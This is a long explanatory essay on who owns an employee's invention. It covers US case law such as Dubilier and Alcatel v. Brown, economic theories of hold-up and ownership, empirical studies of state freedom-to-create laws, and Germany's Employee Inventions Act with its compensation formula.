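# Who owns an employee's invention: effects on research incentives, secrecy and job moves, and what they suggest for AI-generated research

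## How ownership of an invention can affect effort, secrecy and job moves

Most inventors today are employees. When a chemist at a drug company invents something, the law must give the rights either to the chemist or to the company. Countries have different rules on this, and some have changed theirs abruptly. Economists and lawyers study these rules because they can affect how hard people work on new ideas, how much they tell their employers and the public, and whether they stay in their jobs. AI developers now face a version of the problem, since a model can produce a proof or a molecule that no employee thought of.

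An employee invention is anything someone invents while employed, whether or not inventing is part of the job. The definition covers both a research chemist's new compound and a gadget that the company's accountant builds in a garage at weekends, and the hard cases fall between these two.

### Who owns the invention by default

Under American patent law, the person who makes an invention owns the right to patent it, and an employer gets that right only if the inventor transfers it, which lawyers call an assignment. The U.S. Supreme Court traced this principle back to the Patent Act of 1790 in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011). Paying the inventor a salary does not transfer the right.

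The U.S. Supreme Court settled the details in *United States of America v. Dubilier Condenser Corporation* (1933). Francis Dunmore and Percival Lowell worked in the radio laboratory of the Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, where their group was assigned to work on radio for aircraft. In 1921 they worked out, on their own initiative, how to run a radio receiver from household alternating current instead of batteries. Their chief let them perfect the device in the laboratory. They patented it, and the government sued for the patents, arguing that its employees had made the invention in its building.

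The government lost. An employee who is hired to solve a particular problem and solves it owes the employer the patent, because the solution is what the employer paid for. The Court did not extend this hired-to-invent rule to general research jobs, even those in the same field as the invention. The government could keep a shop right, which lets an employer go on using, free of charge, an invention that an employee made on its time and with its materials. A shop right does not let the employer stop others from using the invention, and that power stayed with the two inventors and the company they had licensed.

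These default rules now matter mainly when there is no written agreement. Shoemaker (2024), in *The Case for a Uniform Invention Assignment Agreement Act (UIAAA)*, describes how American courts gradually shifted from favoring inventors to favoring employers as research moved into corporate laboratories. Corporations received 12% of US patents in 1885 and more than 75% in 1950. To avoid the uncertainty of the default rules, employers began using pre-invention assignments, which are contract clauses signed on hiring that give the employer the employee's future inventions. Some contracts add a holdover clause, which covers inventions the employee makes for a period after leaving. Courts generally enforce both.

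The wording of an agreement can still decide who owns an invention. In the Stanford case a research fellow, Mark Holodniy, had promised the university that he would "agree to assign" his inventions. He then went to a small company, Cetus, to learn a laboratory technique, and signed a visitor's form saying that he "do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever came of the visit. The visit led to a way to measure HIV in blood. The appeals court read the first document as a promise to assign later and the second as an immediate transfer, so Cetus's successor, Roche, became a co-owner and Stanford could not sue it. The Supreme Court did not change that reading.

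Under copyright, by contrast, the employer owns what an employee writes as part of the job from the moment it exists, without further paperwork (Simmons 2012, *Inventions Made for Hire*). A company therefore owns its programmer's code at once, but the programmer owns any patentable idea in that code until a contract transfers it.

### Patent or trade secret

Whoever owns the rights must then choose how to protect the invention. A patent lets its owner exclude everyone else for a limited number of years, in return for describing the invention well enough for others in the field to reproduce it. The Court in *Dubilier* noted that an inventor may instead keep the invention secret and profit from it for as long as the secret lasts.

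The US patent office normally publishes a patent application eighteen months after the first filing. An applicant who files only in the United States can ask the office not to publish the pending application, and any applicant can pay a fee to have it published sooner (Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues, 2025, *The Assignment of Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*).

A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It needs no filing and has no expiry date, but it gives no protection against a rival who works out the same thing independently. A patent stays in force when the inventor resigns, but an employee who knows a trade secret may take that knowledge with her when she leaves, which is one reason companies that rely on secrecy worry so much about losing staff.

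The biggest discoveries may be the most likely to stay secret. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little Patents and Big Secrets*, modelled a firm whose patent gives only limited protection, so that publishing the details also helps imitators. In their model, small inventions attract no imitation, and firms protect large ones mostly by secrecy. Patents do seem to have given limited protection in practice. Anton, Greene and Yao cite a 1981 study of 48 innovations, about 70% of them patented, in which competitors had copied about 60% within four years. The sample is old and small, and protection varies widely between industries.

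### Three flows of knowledge

Writers on this subject use "disclosure" both for internal reporting, when an employee tells the employer about an invention, and for publication, when the owner makes the finding public in a patent document, a paper or some other way. A company can have excellent internal reporting and publish nothing, and a rule that makes employers more willing to publish could make employees less willing to report. Knowledge also spreads without any document when people change jobs and take what they know with them.

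Most of the evidence on all three comes from patent records, which suit some of these questions much better than others.

Researchers can rarely see whether employees report their inventions to their employers. A patent in the company's name implies that the inventor told the company at some point. But no patent results if the company shelves the reported invention or keeps it secret, or if the employee never mentions the idea. The closest evidence of non-reporting is a patent that the inventor holds personally. Armstrong and colleagues found that inventors had kept 12.8% of 171,009 US patents filed from 2003 to 2006. About 17% of these dated from a period when the inventor was also filing patents for a single employer. Even then, the employer may have known about the idea and let the inventor keep it.

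Publication is easier to measure, at least for patented inventions. Patent records give exact dates, and researchers can count requests for early publication, which are deliberate choices. But the records leave out secrets, so researchers can't use them to tell a discovery that a firm kept secret from one that nobody made. Armstrong and colleagues used only successful applications, and they caution that their results may not hold for unpatented inventions.

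Patent data show a job move only when an inventor patents again under a new employer. An engineer who leaves for a competitor that keeps its inventions secret, or leaves to become a manager, appears never to have moved. A rule that pushed firms towards secrecy could therefore lower both measured invention and measured mobility, even if people went on inventing and changing jobs as before.

### Hold-up and the theory of ownership

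An employment contract cannot settle everything in advance, because nobody can describe an invention or agree a price for it before it exists. Economists call such a contract incomplete. When something comes up that the contract does not cover, the parties have to bargain, and the one with legal control of the invention has the stronger position. If the other has already put money or years of work into the project, the stronger party can use that control to extract better terms, a problem known as hold-up.

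Economists who study employee inventions have mostly worried about hold-up by the employee. A company pays for the laboratory, and the key engineer learns how to make the product work, then threatens to take that knowledge to a rival. Armstrong and colleagues describe how an employer may guard against this by steering staff towards projects that would be useless elsewhere, placing them where competitors are scarce, or delaying publication of successes that would draw rivals' attention to its best people.

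The employer can also be the source of hold-up. The engineer might report her idea and receive no extra pay. Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee (2018), in *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship*, note that in traditional economic models of breakaway start-ups, people leave to found their own companies because they expect the employer to take their idea if they reveal it.

Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*, turned the problem into a theory of who should own what. A researcher supplies effort and a customer, who will use the result, supplies money and equipment. More of either raises the chance of success. Aghion (2016), in the lecture slides *Incitations à innover*, goes through the reasoning in order:

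1. The two sign a contract that says only who will own the innovation.
2. Each decides how much to put in, and no court could verify either amount.
3. If the project succeeds, they bargain over the proceeds.

If the customer owns the result, the researcher gets nothing from success, so she makes no effort, while the customer invests fully. If the researcher owns it, she still needs the customer to make use of it, so they split the value in half, and each puts in something, though less than if they stood to gain the whole. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose contribution matters more. Aghion uses this to explain why independent universities and laboratories do much of the world's basic research, where the researcher's ideas count for most, while companies do applied research in-house.

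Zero effort is too extreme, because people also work for promotion, reputation or the enjoyment of solving a problem. The Court in *Dubilier* recorded that scientific curiosity alone had led Dunmore to the question of alternating current. The theory concerns the extra effort that a stake in the outcome can encourage, which could be large or small.

A researcher who ought to own the innovation may be unable to afford it, in which case the funder takes the rights even though the project suffers. Aghion reports a test by Josh Lerner and Robert Merges on 200 American biotechnology contracts. Research firms with more capital of their own gave up far fewer rights, as the theory implies. But funders also got a large share of the rights in early-stage projects, where the researchers' input ought to matter most. Aghion suggests that the shortage of cash may outweigh everything else, that the sample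 may be too small, or that drug development may be unusually expensive from the start. If the first explanation is right, ownership in practice may depend more on who had the money than on whose effort needed encouraging.

Ownership affects openness as well as effort. Aghion points out that a researcher who owns an innovation may hold back information about it because she fears the customer will use it to develop the next innovation before she does.

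*Expropriation and inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) starts later, when the idea already exists and the inventor has no property right in it. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) summarises how the inventor in that model can still get paid, even though a buyer must hear the idea to judge it and could then use it for free. She tells one firm everything, and the firm pays her because she could still sell the idea to a competitor and destroy its monopoly. Suppose the idea is worth 100 to one firm alone but only 30 to each of two firms that share it. A competitor would pay up to 30, and the first firm would lose 70 if she sold, so it offers her a little over 30 to keep quiet. Anything that stops her from selling to a competitor, such as an enforceable assignment clause, also removes the firm's reason to pay her.

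The bargain does not always work. In Anton and Yao's *Start-ups, Spin-offs, and Internal Projects* (1995), an employee with a private discovery sometimes leaves to found a company even though she and her employer would have earned more in total by developing it together. She can also stay in her job and keep the discovery secret, and patent records would not show this.

Paying employees generously for discoveries might ease these problems, but it creates another inside the firm. The law professors Bankman and Gilson argue that when an employer bids for its staff's inventions, the staff have an incentive to keep their research from one another, and the laboratory as a whole may then produce less.

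### A worked example on shares

A numerical example helps show why the size of the inventor's share matters. Suppose a discovery would be worth 100 but has no chance of happening without extra effort by the inventor or spending by the employer. The inventor's effort adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success, but the extra evenings and failed attempts are a burden to her equal to 12. The employer can spend 20 to add 40 points. Both are worth doing because the effort brings in 30 on average and the spending 40.

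However, each party considers only its own share of the gain. If the inventor has a 40% share, she earns 40% of the 30 that her effort brings in, or 12, which just covers her cost. With a smaller share, she does not make the effort. The employer keeps the rest, and its spending is worthwhile only if it keeps at least half of the 40 that the spending brings in. It therefore won't spend if the inventor's share is above 50%.

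| Inventor's share | Who contributes | Chance of success | Inventor's net gain | Employer's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Employer | 40% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| One third | Employer | 40% | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 40% | Both | 70% | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| 50% | Both | 70% | 23 | 15 | 38 |
| All | Inventor | 30% | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A reform in 2003 left researchers at Norway's universities with a one-third share. In this example, that share would cost the employer 13.3 without inducing the effort, because the effort would earn the inventor 10 and cost her 12. If the effort cost her 9, one third would be enough. Whether a share is large enough therefore depends on quantities that nobody observes directly.

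The employer in the table does better by giving away 40% than by keeping everything, but a small change in the assumptions can reverse this, so a law may still be needed. If the discovery had a 10% chance of happening without either contribution, the employer would net 30 by keeping everything and 28 by sharing, although the employer and employee together would still gain far more from sharing. A promise of 40% must also be binding, because once the discovery exists, the employer has an incentive to offer less.

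The arithmetic is the same whoever owns the patent. An employer could own it, decide whether to license or publish the invention, and still owe the inventor 40% of the proceeds. When a law changes ownership and pay at the same time, it is hard to tell which change affected people's behaviour.

### Measuring the effect of a rule

Hiring booms, recessions and new technologies also change how much people invent and how often they move, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of a new rule. Researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by the rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose 20% of inventors in the affected states changed employer before a ruling and 15% after it, while in other states the share fell from 22% to 20%. The drop was 5 points in the affected states and 2 points in the others, so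 the estimated effect of the ruling is a 3-point drop.

This comparison is reliable only if, without the ruling, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check that directly, so researchers look at whether the groups were changing by similar amounts before the ruling. Armstrong and colleagues did so for five outcomes. For one of them, how widely later patents cited an invention, a gap was already opening, though in the opposite direction to the effect they found. They also compared inventors who worked for the same company in the same year but under different state rules, so that a company's bad year would affect both groups alike.

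The comparison can still be misleading if a company responds to the new rule by moving research from one state to another, because the rule then affects both groups.

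## Alcatel v. Brown and the US states that protect spare-time inventions

The court ruling that Armstrong and colleagues used for their comparison came from a Texas dispute over a computer program that nobody had written yet. Evan Brown was a programmer at DSC Communications, a telecommunications equipment company in Plano, near Dallas. In 1987 he had signed a pre-invention assignment giving DSC any invention he conceived or developed while he worked there. The contract exempted ideas he declared when he joined, but he did not declare his idea for the program.

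### Evan Brown's idea

Programmers write readable code, which a tool turns into the binary instructions that a computer runs. Brown wanted to automate the reverse step, turning binary code back into readable code. Many companies in the 1990s still depended on mainframe-era programs, and such a method would have let them move those programs to faster machines. Brown said he had been thinking about the problem since the mid-1970s and that the last part of the answer came to him in 1996, away from work.

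Brown wrote to his supervisor at DSC that he had solved the design and asked whether the company would help him develop it. He told Salon (2004) that he thought it best to be open because he knew DSC had sued former employees. He was confident that DSC could not own something that existed only in his head, and he expected it to sign a release and let him carry on.

DSC and Brown bargained for about a year. According to a 2001 profile in D Magazine, a Dallas monthly, DSC offered Brown up to $2 million from what the tool saved its customers, plus half the profits from sales to other companies. He asked for $5 million and half the profits. In April 1997 he took a week's holiday in Paris, and when he came back DSC fired and sued him. The company believed he had gone to sell the idea to Alcatel, a French competitor, but he denied it. Alcatel was negotiating to buy DSC at the time, and it took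 over the lawsuit after completing the purchase in 1998.

DSC had asked the court to declare that it owned Brown's idea and to make him disclose it in full. Searches of his house and hard drives found nothing, since he had never written the idea down. In 2000 the court refused to let the case go on until he disclosed it. From June to September he drove 160 miles each working day to Alcatel's offices and wrote 400 pages of code without pay. Alcatel said the program did not work and he must be holding something back, while Brown insisted he had handed over everything. Even with the court's support, the company could not get a working product without the willing help of the one person who understood the idea.

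In July 2002 the trial judge gave Alcatel full rights to the idea without a jury trial and ordered Brown to pay its legal fees of $332,000. Brown had already gone bankrupt and sold his house, his car and his plane. A Texas appeals court upheld the judgment in 2004, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

### How far the idea was from his job

Neither patent nor copyright law protects an idea that exists only in someone's head. The judges in *Alcatel v. Brown* relied instead on the contract, which defined inventions more broadly than patent law does. Its definition covered patentable matters but was "not limited to" them (quoted in Wu, Pang and Ren, 2024, *The Legal Environment of Side Project Ownership and IT Innovation*).

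In *Alcatel USA, Inc. v. Brown*, the main legal critique of the trial judgment, Lai (2003) argued that the agreement was unenforceable and that Brown's idea was not an invention in any sense US intellectual property law recognizes. Lai also argued that such a tool fell outside both the company's business and Brown's job.

The appeal judges cited evidence against that last argument in their opinion, which a reader quoted at length in the comments on MJ's *Does Your Employer Own Your Thoughts?* (2004), a post on the technology site Slashdot. Brown managed the group that looked after the company's tools for converting readable code into low-level code, and part of his job was to convert low-level code back into readable code by hand. The company looked into automating this reverse conversion in 1993 and 1995, and in 1993 Brown supervised the employee investigating it and received a report on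 the work. The judges also pointed to his own memo of April 1996, in which he wrote that he had "developed a method" of conversion. Brown told Salon that he should have written "solving" instead of "solved".

On the facts in the opinion, Brown looks like a manager who had worked out at home the answer to a question his employer was already studying. Popular accounts instead described a company that owned its programmer's private thoughts. Brown represented himself before the trial court, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ex-employee's idea is owned by Alcatel*, so the judge may not have heard the best version of his argument.

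### The freedom-to-create laws

Eight states had already passed freedom-to-create laws, which void an assignment clause where it covers inventions that employees make on their own time, without the employer's resources, and that are unrelated to its business. Minnesota passed the first in 1977, and California and Washington followed in 1979. Wu and colleagues list five more: North Carolina (1981), Illinois (1983), Delaware (1984), Kansas (1986) and Utah (1989). New Jersey passed a similar law in 2018, and New York did so in 2023.

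California's law voids any clause claiming an invention that an employee made wholly outside working hours, with no help from the company's trade secrets, premises, tools or materials. Two large exceptions let an employer claim inventions that relate to its business or to research it is demonstrably planning, and inventions that result from work the employee did for it. In a dispute, the employee has to prove that the law applies. The employer may also require staff to report all their inventions in confidence, including those it cannot own.

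The table shows who would normally own three kinds of invention. The middle column assumes a contract that assigns everything, as Brown's did.

| Invention | No contract | Broad contract, no state law | Broad contract, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution to a problem the employer hired the person to solve | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Made at home, related to the employer's business | Usually employee | Employer | Employer |
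| Made at home, unrelated to the employer's business | Employee | Employer | Employee |

The laws therefore change the outcome only in the last row. Brown's idea belonged in one of the first two rows, so he would probably have lost in California too. In the studies that follow, researchers treat *Alcatel v. Brown* as a change in the rules for spare-time inventions in general, although the case concerned an invention closely related to Brown's job.

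Employers vary in how much they claim. In a 2020 survey of open-source contributors that Wu and colleagues cite, fewer than half said they were free to do such work without their employer claiming any of it. In 2017 GitHub, which hosts software projects, began letting its staff keep the rights to personal projects even when they used company resources. Some people negotiate their own terms. A contractor who commented on MJ's post reported crossing out clauses at about half a dozen companies, including claims to inventions made at any hour, and said only one company had objected.

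### Job moves after the ruling

Armstrong and colleagues used 389,451 observations, each pairing one inventor with one patent filed between 2003 and 2006. They treated 2003 and 2004 as the period before the ruling and 2005 and 2006 as the period after. They counted nine states as protected and excluded inventors living in Texas, in case local politics or lobbying had influenced the courts there. Their main comparison is between colleagues at the same company, such as an engineer in the Massachusetts office and a counterpart in the California office, whom the ruling should not have affected.

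They report most effects as a percentage of the average. The average inventor in their 2004 data had a 22.8% chance of changing employer within five years, and they estimate that the ruling lowered this by 3.7 percentage points, or about four fewer job changers per 100 inventors. The 16% they report is 3.7 divided by 22.8. A reader who took it for percentage points would wrongly conclude that the rate had fallen to about 7%.

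| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect | Effect as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor files a patent with a new employer within a year | 8.8% | −1.9 points | −21% |
| Inventor changes employer within five years | 22.8% | −3.7 points | −16% |
| Inventor keeps the patent | 6.8% | −0.016 points | −0.2% |
| Range of firms whose patents the inventor draws on (0 to 100) | 51.1 | +1.4 | +3% |
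| Range of firms that later cite the patent (0 to 100) | 32.7 | +1.7 | +5% |

The 16% figure has a standard error of only 0.8 points, but it does not come from a difference-in-differences comparison. To make sure that all the job moves happened after the ruling, Armstrong and colleagues used only inventors observed in 2004 and compared those in affected states with colleagues in protected ones. The comparison has no earlier period, so if inventors in the protected states had always changed jobs more often, that difference would show up as an effect of the ruling. California makes this a serious possibility because it has more inventors than any other state, and its courts have long refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar a departing employee from joining or founding a competitor for a time.

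The 21% drop in the first row is better evidence because it compares the change over time in the two groups, but it is much less precise. With a standard error of 0.9 points, the data are compatible with a drop of about 1% to about 41% of the average. *What Happened After a Court Ruled That Employers "Own Your Brain"* (Blumberg 2025) reported that an earlier draft, which covered only public companies, gave a 24% fall in departures to competitors over five years. The direction was the same in both samples, but the size depended on who was in them.

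In the same 2004 comparison, Armstrong and colleagues also found that affected inventors were 193% more likely to move to a protected state. They take this as a sign that inventors seek out places where they can keep their ideas. The estimated gap was 4.5 percentage points, about twice the average rate of 2.3%, which implies that inventors who already lived in protected states such as California hardly ever counted as making such a move. Inventors in unprotected states such as Massachusetts could make one, so some gap would probably have appeared even without the ruling.

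### Publication and the range of research

The study's best evidence concerns the kind of research people did. Armstrong and colleagues scored each patent by how widely its citations were spread among companies and other organizations. A patent scores 0 if all its later citations come from one company, and 80 if five companies supply an equal share each. After the ruling, patents by affected inventors cited a slightly wider range of organizations and were cited by a slightly wider range. The researchers think employers became less afraid of losing people and so let them work on ideas that would be useful elsewhere. The changes are small, but they come from a before-and-after comparison with hundreds of thousands of observations.

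The evidence on publication is much weaker. If employers delay publication for fear of poaching, stronger ownership should lead them to publish sooner. Only 511 of the 171,009 patents (about 0.3%) involved a request for early publication. Affected companies were 39% more likely to make such a request in the simpler analysis, but the increase was no longer statistically significant once Armstrong and colleagues also controlled for differences between individual inventors.

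When companies did ask, they asked 13% sooner in the first analysis and 4% sooner in the second. But at least half of the requests came on the day of the first filing, which left little room to ask sooner. The second analysis also separates the effects of each inventor, city, employer and technology using only 941 observations, so its estimate rests on very few real comparisons. Most of these patents would have become public within eighteen months anyway. The result doesn't show whether companies patented discoveries that they would otherwise have kept secret.

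Companies may also have moved their research. Those with more inventors in affected states in 2003 later did a larger share of their patenting there and filed in a slightly wider range of technologies. If they were moving projects out of California because of the ruling, the estimated effects would partly reflect where they located those projects.

### Fewer software and hardware patents

Wu and colleagues studied the same ruling and reached a less favorable conclusion. They looked only at information technology, where side projects are common and people can do serious work on a home computer. Their data covered about 1.5 million patent applications from 1992 to 2011, and they dated the change from the 2002 trial judgment. They included only company-owned patents because they wanted to know whether control over side projects affected what employees produced at work.

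In a comparison of whole states, company-owned IT patents fell by 24% in the states without a protective law, relative to the eight states with one. The fall was about 5.5% in a comparison of similar counties and about 2% for individual inventors. The state comparison may give a small state as much weight as a large one, which could partly explain why its estimate is larger. All three estimates show a fall, but the 24% figure is the least convincing.

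The remaining patents received more citations, about 1.6 more per patent in the state comparison and 0.1 more for individual inventors. Inventors also concentrated on fewer technical fields and became less likely to enter new ones, though the share of their work in new fields fell by less than one percentage point. Wu and colleagues suggest that people with fewer ideas of their own to pursue put more effort into each work project. They warn that this narrower focus could hurt companies in the long run.

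More citations per patent do not necessarily mean better inventions. Suppose an engineer used to file four patents, which received 12, 10, 8 and 2 citations, an average of 8. If she stops pursuing the weakest one, the average rises to 10, although none of her inventions has improved.

The choice of comparison states is a more serious problem. California and Washington are home to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and their software industries grew for many reasons during these years. Wu and colleagues found that patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before the lawsuit. Their result also held when they compared the affected states with a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected states chosen to match the affected states' earlier record. Neither check can rule out that California's industry began growing faster after 2002 for unrelated reasons.

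### When employees gained rights

The freedom-to-create laws took rights away from employers, so they test the opposite change. Alok and Subramanian (2023), in *Does Strengthening the Property Rights of Employee-Inventors Spur Innovation?*, compared patenting in seven states that passed such laws with that in synthetic control states. The number of patents rose by 14%, and their quality also rose, as measured by citations and other indicators. The increase appeared in companies with and without earlier patents, and in research useful only to one company as well as in research of general use.

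They argue that the laws reduced hold-up by the employer, which had discouraged inventors from making the effort. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2012), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, found a similar benefit from state laws against unfair dismissal, which also limit what an employer can do to an inventor after the invention is made.

However, it is not obvious why research specific to the company also grew, since the laws protect only inventions unrelated to the employer's business. Employees with a safe fallback may bargain harder and work harder in general. The states that passed these laws may also have been becoming more inventive for other reasons. This is difficult to rule out for California, because a synthetic control has to be built from other states and none looks much like it.

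### Whether the three studies conflict

The two studies that measured the number of patents have consistent results. Patenting rose when employees gained rights and fell, at least in IT, when they lost them. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate the change in total patenting, so their results are compatible with either a rise or a fall.

The studies of research range measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Armstrong and colleagues counted how many organizations a patent drew on, while Wu and colleagues counted the technical fields an inventor worked in. An inventor can specialize in one field and still cite more people within it. Wu and colleagues also found that inventors drew on a wider mix of fields they already knew. A company can also spread into more technologies while each of its inventors covers fewer.

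The results on patent quality do conflict. Citations per patent rose after employees gained rights in the 1970s and 1980s, and rose again after employees lost them in the 2000s. Both effects could be real if the first increase came from more ambitious research and the second from dropping weak patents. The studies also cover different decades and industries. But citations are a rough measure of quality, and one of the increases may have nothing to do with ownership.

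Stronger rights for the employer reduce hold-up by employees, which is mostly what Armstrong and colleagues measured, but increase hold-up by the employer, which Alok and Subramanian studied. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, which effect is larger should depend on whose contribution matters more. An employee with a laptop can develop a software idea without much help, so taking away her rights may do more harm in software than in drug research, where the company pays for laboratories and trials. Comparing the ruling's effects on the number of patents in the two industries would test this, but none of the three studies did so.

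### How much a Texas ruling could change

The appeals court's decision bound only Texas courts. Elsewhere it was persuasive precedent, which judges could follow but did not have to. Armstrong and colleagues left Texas out, so every effect they report comes from states where the ruling was not binding. For it to change behavior there, companies, inventors or their lawyers had to hear of it and expect local judges to agree.

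That is possible, as the case attracted a lot of press. Wu and colleagues surveyed 104 IT workers through an online job site, and 58% said they knew of it, but the group was small and self-selected, and they answered many years later. Lawyers at the time disagreed about the case's importance. Jim Lai, who wrote the critique, told Salon that it was the first time a court had enforced such an agreement on something that did not yet exist, and that employers might use it to stop people from changing jobs. Marc Greenberg, who directed the intellectual property law program at Golden Gate University, did not think the case unusual enough to change employment contracts much. American courts had already generally enforced broad assignment clauses, so the ruling may have mostly confirmed existing law.

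The main weakness of this explanation is that ownership barely changed. The ruling should have made inventors keep fewer patents, but the share they kept fell by only 0.016 points, a result of borderline statistical significance. Comparing people within one company may detect this change poorly, since a patent the inventor keeps does not name a company. Even so, patents that people kept while apparently employed elsewhere made up only about 2% of the sample. If job moves really fell by a fifth, the ruling must have influenced many inventors who had no spare-time patent to lose.

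Fear of a lawsuit could explain such a wide effect. Brown was out of work for all seven years of his case, and he said that technology firms were interested in him but would not talk until it was over. A company considering an engineer may worry that her old employer will claim whatever she brings with her, whether or not a court would agree. If so, the ruling reduced mobility by making legal claims more threatening. Clearer rules might then have much of the same effect as stronger ownership, or increase mobility if they favored the employee.

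The two studies of the ruling also disagree about when it took effect. Wu and colleagues start from the 2002 judgment, while Armstrong and colleagues treat 2003 and 2004 as normal years because an appeal was pending. If inventors had already reacted in 2002, Armstrong and colleagues would understate the effect. Their two years of data after the ruling are too few to show whether a lasting change in incentives led people to choose different projects or careers.

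Studies differ on which states protect spare-time inventions. Alok and Subramanian studied seven states, Wu and colleagues count eight, and Armstrong and colleagues add Nevada to make nine. Nevada does not belong on the list. Its statute gives the employer patentable inventions and trade secrets that employees develop in the course of their jobs and that relate directly to their work, unless a written agreement says otherwise. It does not stop an employer from claiming more by contract. Nevada has relatively few inventors, so including it probably makes little difference, and if anything should make the measured effect of the ruling slightly too small.

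### Telling the employer

Patents also cannot show how the case affected whether employees reported ideas to their employers, which may have been its main effect. Brown lost after telling his employer about his idea in writing. Carl Khalil, a lawyer who advised employees on their contracts, told Salon that Brown should have taken the company's offer. Greenberg thought Brown should have been more guarded, or resigned and spent the next 18 months building the program, since DSC would have struggled to prove when he had the idea. In 2017 a technology writer quoted by Armstrong and colleagues still cited the case as a lesson to employees "to keep their mouths closed if they have a brilliant idea".

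An employee who follows this advice doesn't patent the idea while she is employed, and the company never learns about it. She might start a company later or forget about the idea. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe side projects directly. In their survey, 77% of respondents said learning about the case had made them more concerned about who owned their side projects, and 65% said they would do more such work in a state with a protective law. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers are consistent with the lawyers' advice.

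A freedom-to-create law makes it safer to tell the employer about an unrelated invention, because the company can't take it. It does much less for someone like Brown, whose idea was close to his work. An employee in that position may still lose the invention by reporting it and get nothing in return, since the state laws do not require employers to pay for the inventions they keep. *State Legislation Governing Ownership Rights in Inventions Under Employee Invention Agreements*, a legal comparison of the Minnesota, California and Washington laws, describes stronger bills that Congress had considered, which followed the German model and would have given inventors a share of licensing profits. Supporters, including labor unions, worried that the United States was becoming less inventive than other countries. Congress never passed the bills, and the states adopted the milder laws.

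## Germany's Employee Inventions Act

Germany's Employee Inventions Act of 1957 was the model for the bills that Congress never passed. It lets an employer take over almost any patentable invention connected with the job, much as a pre-invention assignment does in the United States, but the employer must pay the inventor for each one. The employee cannot waive this payment in the employment contract.

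The Act settled a conflict between two older rules. German employment law gives an employer the results of its staff's work, while patent law gives an invention to the person who made it. The conflict concerns 80 to 90% of German inventions, the share made by employees according to Wündisch's *Employee-Inventors Compensation In Germany*.

### From the report to the payment

The German Patent and Trade Mark Office (DPMA) publishes the law in English as the *Employee Inventions Act* (1957). Its main rules cover service inventions, which are patentable inventions that come out of the employee's tasks or rest largely on the company's experience or activities. They follow a fixed order:

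1. The employee must report the invention immediately, in a separate notice that describes the problem, the solution, how she reached it and what her co-workers contributed.
2. The employer may claim the invention, which transfers all the property rights. Since a reform in 2009, the law presumes a claim unless the employer releases the invention within four months of the report.
3. The employer must apply for a German patent without delay. If it does not, the employee can set a deadline and then file in the employer's name and at its expense.
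4. The employer owes the employee reasonable compensation. If the two cannot agree on an amount, the employer sets one, and the employee has two months to object.
5. Either side can take a dispute to an Arbitration Board at the patent office, free of charge. The board proposes a settlement, which becomes binding unless one of them objects within a month. Current employees must normally go to the board before they can sue.

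Before 2009, an employer that missed the four-month deadline for claiming an invention lost it to the employee, according to the law firm Bardehle's guide *Employee Inventions Law*. Since the reform, the employer owns the invention if it does nothing, but the employee still has a right to payment. Comparing inventions reported before and after the change could therefore help isolate the effect of ownership, though companies that already claimed every reported invention would have noticed little difference.

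Employees own their other inventions but have more duties than employees in California. They must tell the employer about each one unless it is obviously of no use to the company. If they want to exploit an invention themselves while still employed, and it falls within the company's field, they must first offer the company a non-exclusive licence on reasonable terms.

Under the Act, Evan Brown's idea would probably have counted as a service invention, because his employer was already studying the problem. He would have had to report it, and DSC could have claimed it, but a contract signed in 1987 could not have removed his right to compensation. This assumes the idea was patentable, which is doubtful for a program that nobody had written.

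### The formula

Under the Act, compensation should reflect the invention's commercial usefulness, the employee's duties and position, and the company's contribution, but the Act gives no formula. The labour ministry's 1959 guidelines provide one. They are not binding, but the board and the courts use them. In the usual method, the payment is the sales made with the invention multiplied by a notional royalty rate and a share factor.

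The royalty rate is what the company would have paid an outside inventor for a licence. The share factor is the part of the credit that belongs to the employee instead of the company. Suppose a product brings in €10 million, an outsider would have charged 3%, and the share factor is 15%. The invention is then worth €300,000, and the employee receives €45,000. Two employees who contributed equally would get €22,500 each.

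The share factor depends on a points system. An employee gets up to six points for finding the problem on her own initiative, up to six for solving it without the company's help or know-how, and up to eight depending on how little her job calls for inventing. On that last scale, an apprentice scores eight and a head of research scores one. In Bardehle's example, a chemist who improves a process outside her own area scores 17 points, which converts to a share factor of 72%. Bardehle describes 20 to 25% as more typical.

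These rules reward people for doing more than their salary covers, which seems fair, but professional researchers get the smallest shares. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning would suggest giving them the largest, since their effort often matters most in a company laboratory, though salaries and promotions may motivate them instead.

The inputs are also easy to dispute. *Bericht aus der Schiedsstelle nach dem Gesetz über Arbeitnehmererfindungen* (Rabe, 2025), a talk by the Arbitration Board's chair, describes an employee who accepted a lump sum of 98,963 marks (€50,599) in 2001. The two sides had assumed seven years of steady sales, a 5% royalty and a 25% share factor. But the company used the invention until the patent expired in 2017, and sales reached €65.9 million. The employee applied the 2001 rates to the actual sales and calculated a total payment of €823,901.

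The board also started from a 5% royalty. Following the guidelines, it reduced the rate in steps as sales grew, which brought the average to about 2%. It set the share factor at 7%.

| Case | Sales | Royalty rate | Share factor | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | €10 million | 3% | 15% | €45,000 |
| Chemist working outside her area | €800,000 a year | 3.5% | 72% | €20,160 a year |
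| Lump-sum dispute, employee's figures | €65.9 million | 5% | 25% | €823,901 |
| Lump-sum dispute, board's figures | €65.9 million | about 2% | 7% | €91,413 |

The employee received nothing more. The lump sum was worth €65,186 in 2019 prices, 29% less than the board's figure. The board did not think that gap was large enough to override an agreement.

### Inventions the company keeps secret

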